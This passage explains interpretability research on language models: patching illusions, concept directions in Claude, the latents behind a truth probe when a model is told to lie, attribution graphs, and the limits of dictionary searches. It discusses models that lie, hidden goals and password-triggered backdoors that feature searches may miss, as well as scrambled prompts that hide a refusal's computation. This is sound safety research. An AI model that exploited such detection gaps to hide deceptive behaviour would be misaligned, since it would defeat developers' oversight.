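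The patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$, which Makelov and colleagues call activating a dormant pathway. This sets $h_2$ to 1, which never happens on real inputs, but the intervention looks realistic because a real input does produce the inserted value along v.

They found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. In this model, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to ignore, and heads in later layers use that signal to choose the other name. Between them is the MLP of layer 8, which an earlier study by Wang and others had found to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as much as possible in the desired way. They applied it to this MLP and to the residual stream after the layer, and measured how much of the model's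 preference for the correct name disappeared:

| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of that direction that the relevant later weights read | 14% | 128% |

When patching removes 100% of the preference, the model prefers neither name on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one. Patching the learned direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. The direction also lost most of its effect without the component that the MLP's output weights ignore. That component can't carry a signal in normal operation because it has no connection to the output.

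Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because they tested the direction on sentences with new names, objects and templates. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Many such directions are possible because this MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect on its output.

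The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' choice between the names was most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this illusion because everything earlier layers add at a token has to pass through it. This makes the illusion somewhat less of a concern for the Claude latents, which also came from the residual stream, but the extreme strengths of the clamps remain a concern.

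Wu and others have disputed that the MLP result is an illusion. The MLP might contain two directions that both carry the signal but normally cancel out, so that patching one stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent but consider it implausible, because their results suggest that such a pair would exist in every MLP between two components that communicate a feature. On either interpretation, patching the whole MLP shows that it makes no net contribution to this signal.

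### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) asked why a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire activation does. On the CausalGym benchmark, the typical score for distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns such directions, is two to three times the score for copying the entire activation.

Let Δ be the difference between two activations, and w the gradient of the output, which gives its sensitivity to small changes in each coordinate. If Δ splits into two perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

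$$w\cdot\Delta = w\cdot\Delta_{\text{part}} + w\cdot\Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

If copying the whole activation changes the output by 1 and copying a part changes it by 3, the rest must change it by −2. So a part has more effect than the whole when the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. The larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates the concept more cleanly.

The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it favours such parts. In a small Qwen model given film reviews, a direction learned this way just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. By this standard, even the 141% that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream may be somewhat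 inflated, since copying everything gave 124%.

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't create this incentive, because the training doesn't use the model's output. But a similar bias could appear if researchers tried thousands of latents and reported the ones with the largest effects. Copying the whole activation requires no training or selection, so it shows how much of an effect the activation itself can account for.

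### Small parts with large effects

A direction's effect doesn't follow from how well it encodes a concept or from its share of the variance. The clearest evidence on variance is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a small part of a concept's vector produced most of the effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

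The lens measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, on average over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here t is the position of the change, and t′ is the same position or any later one. Combining this matrix with the weights that turn the final layer into word predictions gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "rugby" makes Claude more likely to say "rugby", now or later. The paper uses "J-space" for all the sums of a few of these directions (typically up to 25) with positive coefficients.

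In the main test, Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the direction for Claude's choice with the direction for another item that wasn't among its ten most likely answers. The new item reached the top five in 88% of trials.

This is not very surprising, because the method selects directions for their effect on words. The researchers therefore also built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" each concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each vector into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder. As noted earlier, swapping the lens part, which held 6–7% of the variance, succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder succeeded in 5%. The remainder's success rate fell to zero when they held the concept's lens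 coordinates at their original values in every layer, so the remainder had apparently worked by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

These percentages come from swaps that the researchers rescaled to the same size. In an ordinary concept vector, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the lens part. The experiment therefore shows that the lens part has a much larger effect than the remainder at equal size, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

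A second experiment tested concepts that Claude uses without naming them. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. The experiment again used vectors built without the lens, this time for the unspoken concepts in 90 such prompts. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it produced the answer for the new concept in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The rate for the remainder fell to 6% when the lens coordinates were held fixed.

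Swapping in the direction for "ant" might have changed the answer to "6" only because that direction already contained some of the direction for "6". To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept, the animal, with swaps of the answer. The concept swaps took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that Claude works out the animal first and then the number of legs.

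The gap between 61% and 28% is much smaller than the gap between 59% and 5%, but it is in the same direction. Training a dictionary to explain variance does not specifically favour the part of a vector with the strongest effect. The paper reports that only a small fraction of autoencoder latents point in directions aligned with the J-space, and that most of the others represent syntax and bookkeeping.

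### The same information, used in one task and not in another

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Claude short passages that never named the language they were written in. For one Spanish passage, they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the direction for "French" while Claude read the question. Claude said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

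But when Claude had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence in the middle of the text. Results were similar across eight passages. The lens detected the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks, but Claude must have used some other representation of the language to continue the text.

Even a good intervention shows only whether a model uses a feature for the task being tested. The researchers would have concluded that Claude doesn't use this direction if they had tested only continuation, and might have concluded that it controls everything Claude does with the language if they had tested only direct questions.

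They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token over a range of layers, sparing those for words Claude was already likely to say. At the strongest setting, Claude could hardly answer two-step questions like the one about the spider, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive. Anthropic writes in a summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which seems too sweeping. Scores on several tasks fell below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude did much better on maths problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

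### Which latents carry a truth probe's effect?

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, directly tested which of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary carried a linear probe's effect on a model's answers. They gave the open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and compared its scores for the words "True" and "False". The probe, at layer 20, could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

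They ranked the latents in two ways. One ranking used the inner product of each latent's direction with the probe's direction. The other used the gradient, or how much a small change in the latent would change the margin between "True" and "False". The two lists had little in common: only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both, although chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then removed sets of 16 latents by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream:

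| How they chose the 16 latents | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading, including how active the latent is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The size of a change to the activation was again a poor guide to its effect on the answers. Removing the latents closest to the probe's direction took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for those high on both lists, but had half as much effect.

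The paper's title is broader than this result. Choosing latents by their direction alone failed, but removing the whole direction the probe found changed 18.1% of answers, so that direction does matter. The set of latents in the first row also came from the probe, and it had the largest effect on both the probe's reading and the answers.

A simple approximation suggests why. If M is the margin between "True" and "False" and latent i has activation $f_i$, removing that latent changes the margin by roughly

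$$-f_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}$$

A latent has an effect only if its activation and gradient are both nonzero. The ranking by direction uses neither, and the ranking by gradient leaves out the activation. A latent can therefore match a probe closely but have no effect in these prompts because it is never active.

When the researchers chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the shared latents changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the latents that only the probe ranked highly changed 8.5%. The paper's headline gap is larger, at up to 27% against 6%, but the 27% comes from removing 54 latents.

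Removing more latents didn't always have more effect. The share of changed answers peaked at 31% after removing 96 shared latents and fell to 10% after removing all 126, because the last ones pushed the answer the other way. So a small effect from removing a large group doesn't show that its members are unimportant.

It would also be wrong to call these latents the model's mechanism for lying, because removing 16 of the shared ones didn't make the model more honest. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, as 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The imbalance arose partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, but the removal also changed a larger share of the "True" answers (12%) than of the "False" ones (4%). The latents therefore seem to push the model towards answering "True". Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't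 establish a general mechanism of deception and comes mainly from one model, one layer and one dictionary.

### What would a convincing test look like?

Suppose researchers want to show that a model uses a deception latent when it lies. They could start with pairs of similar prompts, with the model lying in one and answering honestly in the other. They would lower the latent in each lie to its value in the matching honest answer, and raise it in each honest answer to its value in the matching lie. Testing several strengths in between would show whether the effect appears within the normal range or only beyond it, as in the network with b. They would also have to check that the activation as a whole still looks normal, because in the network with the dormant pathway the problem was visible in only one hidden number.

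If the model uses the latent to lie, lowering it should make lies less common and raising it should make them more common. If only raising it has an effect, the model may have a backup that takes over when the latent is low. Researchers could check for this by repeating the test with later components held fixed. Or the latent may be able to cause lies but play no part in the ones the model normally tells.

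Intervention experiments also need controls that test less interesting explanations for the same result. Changing random latents by the same amount would show how much any disturbance matters, as random directions did in amnesic probing. But random latents are often inactive on the prompts in question, so latents that are equally active and have similar descriptions are a better comparison. Copying the whole activation from the honest prompt would indicate how large the effect could be. If changing one latent reduces lying more than copying the whole activation does, part of the effect probably comes from changing that latent without the changes in other latents that would normally offset it.

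The researchers should also test behaviour that the intervention ought to leave unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False", which rules out gibberish but not a general bias towards one word. For the deception latent, they could ask the model to summarise a novel about a con artist. If lowering the latent also makes the model miss the con artist's lies, the latent may represent deception as a topic. If lowering it only makes the model agree more with the user, the fall in lying may be a side effect.

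Of the experiments above, the J-space swaps come closest to this standard. They include a comparison with the remainder of each vector, a check on where in the model the swaps take effect, and tasks that the swaps should not affect. But the equal-size swaps don't show what each part does at its natural strength, and the directions came from the lens instead of a dictionary. The clamping experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet meet less of the standard because they used extreme values, although clamping the latent for code errors in opposite directions did have opposite effects.

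## Can the connections between features show how a model computes its answers?

Intervening on a latent can show that an output depends on it, but not the steps in between. To find those steps, researchers have to know how latents at one layer affect latents at later layers. This is hard with sparse autoencoders because MLPs sit between the dictionaries, and a latent's effect on an MLP's output depends on what else is active.

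### Replacing a layer's arithmetic

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder receives an MLP's input x and learns to produce that MLP's output y, again with few latents active:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}x), \qquad \hat{y} = W^{dec}a \approx y$$

Each latent then describes part of the layer's computation by specifying a condition on the input and what the layer adds when that condition holds.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how active latents influence one another and the output on one prompt. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the main nonlinear steps left between latents are attention and normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. The team froze the attention patterns (how much each token position takes from the others) and the rescaling factors at their values for that prompt.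 The input to latent t, before its threshold, is then a plain sum over earlier latents and other sources s:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of s, and $w_{s\to t}$ measures how closely the directions s writes match the template of t after any frozen attention steps. Each term is one edge in the graph. If "Dallas" contributes 6 to a "Texas" latent, "state" contributes 2 and everything else contributes a total of −1, the latent's input is 7, and most of it comes from "Dallas".

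The transcoders don't reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so the team added the missing part of each output back as an error node. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so the graph can't show where its contribution came from. With the errors included, the graph matches the model's output exactly on that prompt. Adding back the errors would produce this match even if the latents were random, so the match is not evidence that the graph is correct.

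A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the team pruned it. They took the absolute value of every edge, scaled the inputs of each node to sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Keeping only the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output typically left 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. People then grouped latents with similar roles by hand.

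### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million latents. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas and then recall the capital, or it might have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin.

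In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. Both routes lead to latents that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The team chose these groups and their labels before testing them on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas latents weakened, the "say a capital" latents barely changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

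The change to "Sacramento" is better evidence than the weakening of the Texas latents. With attention frozen, suppressing Dallas is almost certain to weaken Texas, because the intervention repeats much of the arithmetic that produced the edge. But the effect might not have continued through several later layers to the right city. The intervention strengths are still a concern, as they were in the clamping experiments, because the team often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this was necessary because the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

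The sum 36 + 59 gave a more exact test. The graph had one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed Claude's answer from 95 to 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but not what it would change to.

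### Features that persist through many layers

The Dallas graph used cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues preferred to a separate transcoder for each layer because separate transcoders make a single persistent feature look like a sequence of computations. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark", the graph built with separate transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying old information to stop newer information from drowning it out. If the dictionary at one layer lacks the relevant latent, researchers can't trace the chain any further back.

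Because a cross-layer latent can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones, the reconstruction at layer ℓ combines contributions from all the latents up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

One Copenhagen latent in the first layer can now do the work of the whole chain. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs on an 18-layer research model, with 10 million latents in each case:

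| | Separate transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt to output | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Completeness score: share of the inputs to influential nodes that doesn't come from errors | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score: share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without meeting an error node | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Almost all of the gain in the replacement score seems to come from shorter paths. If each step avoids the error nodes with a probability equal to the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are

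$$0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$$

which are close to the measured ones. Even with cross-layer transcoders, 39% of the weighted influence on the output passes through error nodes.

The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 layers, so the cross-layer version needs 153 blocks of decoder directions instead of 17, and about five times as many weights in total. Ameisen and colleagues report that it still performs as well or better for the same training compute. They estimate that training 2 million cross-layer latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip.

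### Are the shorter paths real?

A shorter path is an improvement only if the model also computes its answer that way. Suppose a model's first MLP turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and its second turns "Texas" into "Austin", where each output is a direction of length 1. A transcoder that copies these steps has two active latents. A cross-layer transcoder could instead use one latent that fires on "Dallas" and writes "Texas" into the first output and "Austin" into the second. Both reconstructions are perfect, but if the penalty is activation times direction length, it is 2 for the two latents and √2, or about 1.41, for the single latent. Training would therefore favour the single latent, even though its answer doesn't depend on "Texas". If someone replaced "Texas" with "California" between the two MLPs, the model would answer "Sacramento" while the transcoder would still produce "Austin".

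This makes the shortcut in the Dallas graph hard to interpret. The California swap is good evidence that Claude uses the two-step route, but it doesn't show whether the direct edges from Dallas to Austin reflect a computation in Claude or only one in the transcoder. Researchers could check by holding the Texas representation fixed in Claude, suppressing Dallas, and seeing whether "Austin" still becomes less likely.

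Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In the Copenhagen example, separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph can't show. They also made the same small changes to the model and to its graph-based replacement, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. In another test, on 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the model. The graphs are therefore useful for finding which latents influence each other, but long chains of steps need to be tested separately.

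A stricter test removes the error nodes and the original MLPs. Goodfire, which replicated the method, calls the result a full replacement model, while a *local* one keeps the error corrections for one prompt. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the full replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the figure is lower than it would be on ordinary text.

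### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude can predict "Sally" as the next word. The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that attention selected that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, without showing how Claude identified 1945 as correct.

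Latents can help to explain attention as well. The attention score between two positions is a product of their activations, $x^\top M z$, where the matrix M comes from the attention head's weights. If latents with directions $v_i$ and $u_j$ reconstruct the two activations, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$x^\top M z \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\,(v_i^\top M u_j)$$

With 100 latents active at each position, each head has 10,000 terms for each pair of positions, one for each pair of latents. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through these interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. This fills a gap in the graphs but makes them larger.

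On some prompts, error nodes hide almost all of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the latents for refusing. This failure is worrying because people who want to get around a model's safeguards have a reason to write unusual prompts.

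Earlier graphs built from sparse autoencoders show how much can depend on the errors. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how the small model Pythia-70M chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". For a set of nodes C, they fixed every other node at its average value and measured how much of the model's preference m for the right verb survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

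Here M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node fixed at its average. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. But some of these nodes were errors, each of which is an entire vector. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that any set of latents could reach, even though the errors made up only 1–15% of the variance. Removing the errors of the MLPs and attention modules did less damage. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different method of estimating influence.

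One likely reason is that an error in the residual stream includes everything the dictionary misses from all earlier layers, while an error in an MLP's output includes only what the dictionary misses from that layer. Cross-layer transcoders approximate MLP outputs rather than the residual stream, so they should avoid the worst of this damage.

A graph shows only active latents, but an answer can also depend on a latent being inactive. Claude has latents that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to know that these latents are inactive. Researchers found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive latents.

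Each graph covers one prompt, and the same behaviour can involve different latents on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. They can also calculate connections that don't depend on the prompt, by comparing one latent's output directions with another's template. But many of the strongest connections join latents that are never active together, so these connections may have no effect on real text.

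People can also misread the latents in a graph. In the addition study, the team could check each latent against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had made many mistakes when they relied on ordinary text examples. They had thought one latent detected any sum ending in 5, when it was specifically for adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common for latents about refusal, because there is no complete list of cases to check.

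Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, so someone who read only the case studies would get the impression that the method usually works. Even in these examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Do connections help to predict what a latent does?

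If connections show how a model uses a latent, they should help researchers predict the effect of changing that latent. Anthropic published a small test of this in its *Circuits Updates* of May 2026. Two latents fired on the word "green" when Claude was asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second latent mostly fed into latents related to writing colours as code, and suppressing it did change the answer when Claude was asked about the code for green.

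To compare connections, they multiplied the direct weight $V_{ij}$ from latent i to latent j by a measure of how active i is when j is active:

$$V_{ij} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

This lowers the score of connections between latents that are never active together. They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, of which only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be the one. A score of 0 means that it always put the right latent first, and guessing would average 0.5:

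| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, these scores would put the right latent at an average position of 2.4 with activating texts alone and 2.1 with all the information, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Connections helped a little, but ten groups are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Activating texts did little better than chance partly because the researchers had chosen latents whose texts looked alike. Still, the result shows that a reasonable description can be almost useless for telling which of several similar latents matters.

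### What would count as a full explanation?

Causal abstraction, a theory developed by Geiger and others, offers a formal standard. It starts with a proposed algorithm and a mapping from the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. For the Dallas prompt, the algorithm could be

$$\text{state} = f(\text{city}), \qquad \text{answer} = g(\text{state})$$

To test a proposed algorithm with causal abstraction, researchers might patch the part of the network that corresponds to "state" from a prompt about Oakland into one about Dallas. The algorithm predicts that the network will then answer "Sacramento". If the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for every such swap, the algorithm is a correct simplified description of the network on those prompts. Ameisen and colleagues consider their replacement models similar in spirit to causal abstraction, but note that causal abstraction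 usually requires researchers to specify a task, whereas transcoders learn without one.

How strict the standard is depends on the kinds of mapping it allows. Sutter and others argued in 2025 that if the mapping can be any function, however complicated, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. A network's activations usually differ from prompt to prompt, so a flexible mapping can in effect identify the prompt and compute the algorithm's variables itself. On the task with sentences about Mary and John, Sutter and others got a perfect match using language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

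The mapping can learn the task instead of finding it in the network, which is also a known problem with powerful probes. Requiring the mapping to be linear prevents much of this, but it assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, which may be false. A passing score is therefore most informative when the mapping is simple and the same mapping fails on a network with random weights.

### Taking the weights apart

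Parameter decomposition avoids training a substitute for the network and divides up the network's own weights. The latest version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes another, $U_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows superposition. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Removing the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, must also leave the output unchanged.

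That last condition is meant to prevent a false explanation. Suppose two pieces contribute +5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would wrongly confirm that neither is needed. Removing only one would change the output by 5. Earlier versions of the method tried random combinations, but this one searches for the combination that changes the output the most.

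Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They report that it traded off sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders under standard training, and that its pieces were about as interpretable and split less. It also works on attention, where it found computations spread over several attention heads. As a demonstration, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and they could foresee the effect.

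These results address several faults of attribution graphs, but they come from a model about a thousand times smaller than the 70-billion-weight model used as an example earlier. The search for damaging combinations also takes extra computation at every training step. The team notes that calling the pieces the network's "ground truth" mechanisms assumes that real networks have such mechanisms.

### Training models that are easier to read

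Researchers can also change the model instead of the interpretability tool. One way is to train it with sparse weights, which Barez and colleagues class as a kind of interpretability by design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and others at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights had to be exactly zero, so each neuron had few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation in Python with the right quotation mark. The remaining parts were often small enough to follow by hand, and the neurons often matched natural concepts.

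The main drawback is that, at a given size, sparser weights made the models worse at predicting text, though easier to read. Larger models improved on both measures, but the team found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing the interpretability. They estimated that these models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models with similar abilities, which rules out training a frontier model this way for now.

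A readable small model also doesn't explain the large model that people use. Gao and others have preliminary results with learned "bridges" that translate between the activations of an ordinary model and a sparse one. Like a transcoder, a bridged sparse model is a substitute for the original and could produce the same activations by different steps.

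## What can an incomplete set of features be relied on for?

An incomplete dictionary can still be useful, depending on what researchers want from it. They use dictionaries to discover concepts they hadn't thought to look for, to detect or change a concept they can already name, and to argue that a model lacks some dangerous concept. Missing latents do the least harm to discovery, because a real finding is still real if the dictionary is missing other concepts. For a named concept, researchers can test whether the dictionary has a good latent and use another method if it doesn't. Missing latents do the most harm to arguments that a concept is absent, because someone who searches the dictionary and finds nothing can't tell whether the model lacks the concept or the dictionary lacks a latent for it.

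### Ruling a concept out

Suppose researchers think there is a 30% chance that a model has learned a dangerous concept, such as a goal its developers never intended. Their dictionary would reveal the concept 60% of the time if the model had it, and would never raise a false alarm. (The largest Claude dictionary had latents for about 60% of the London boroughs, but the number here is only an illustration.) They search and find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the concept is now

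$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 1} = \frac{0.12}{0.82} \approx 15\%$$

Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the concept, and the search would miss it in 120 of them. It would also find nothing in the 700 models without the concept, so 120 of the 820 reassuring results would be wrong. The table gives the probability that remains after a search finds nothing:

| Chance of finding the concept if it is there | Starting from 5% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 70% |
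|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 15% | 48% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 2% |

To get from 30% to below 1%, the search would have to find the concept about 98% of the time.

That chance depends on the whole search. The dictionary has to contain the right latent, the latent has to be active on the texts the researchers examine, its description has to be accurate, and someone has to notice it. If each of these four conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the search succeeds only about 66% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers a prior probability of 30% to about 13%.

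A second dictionary might help. If it also had a 60% chance of revealing the concept, and its failures were independent of the first one's, a second empty search would lower the probability from 15% to about 6%. But dictionaries tend to miss the same rare concepts. If the second dictionary missed everything the first one did, the probability would stay at 15%.

This kind of search is of little use for a concept such as deception, which any model trained on crime novels probably represents. If the search found no deception latent, a gap in the dictionary would be a more likely explanation than the model lacking the concept.

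A developer who argues that a model is safe because nobody found a certain feature has to show how likely the search was to find it if it existed. One way to estimate this is to deliberately train the concept into several copies of the model and count how often the same search finds it. The estimate may be too high, since a planted concept could be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Without such an estimate, a search that finds nothing can mislead, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

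A defender of arguments from absence could answer that the most important concepts are also the easiest to find. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries need fewer latents to capture more frequent concepts. A habit of flattering users, for example, would affect so many conversations that even a modest dictionary should have a latent for it. If a search would find such a trait 99% of the time when it is present, finding nothing is strong evidence that the model doesn't have it.

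This is a good reply for traits that are common in the dictionary's training text. It doesn't help with a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a particular password, because the relevant feature might be active on one token in a billion. The Claude dictionaries were also trained on text without chat conversations, so a trait that appears mainly in conversations could be common in use but rare in their training data. Even a feature with a large effect on behaviour may be missing if it is rare or accounts for little variance. A search that finds no matching feature can therefore support the claim that a model lacks a common trait much better than the claim that it has no hidden one.

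### Detecting or changing a named concept

When researchers can name a concept, they can compare the dictionary with simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it. Poor results on this benchmark therefore can't be due to missing latents.

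For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training texts, half of them containing the concept, and about 72 test texts. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only match words. The detection score is the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text with the concept above a randomly chosen text without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

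For steering, Wu and colleagues had each method push the model to include the concept while answering ordinary instructions. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. The average results were:

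| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| The latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The latent that best detects the concept in the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It did better than the latents on both tasks.

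Choosing the latent with labelled texts, instead of by its description, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionaries usually contained a useful latent, but the descriptions often led to a worse one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss abstract concepts. Even 0.917 is not very impressive, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

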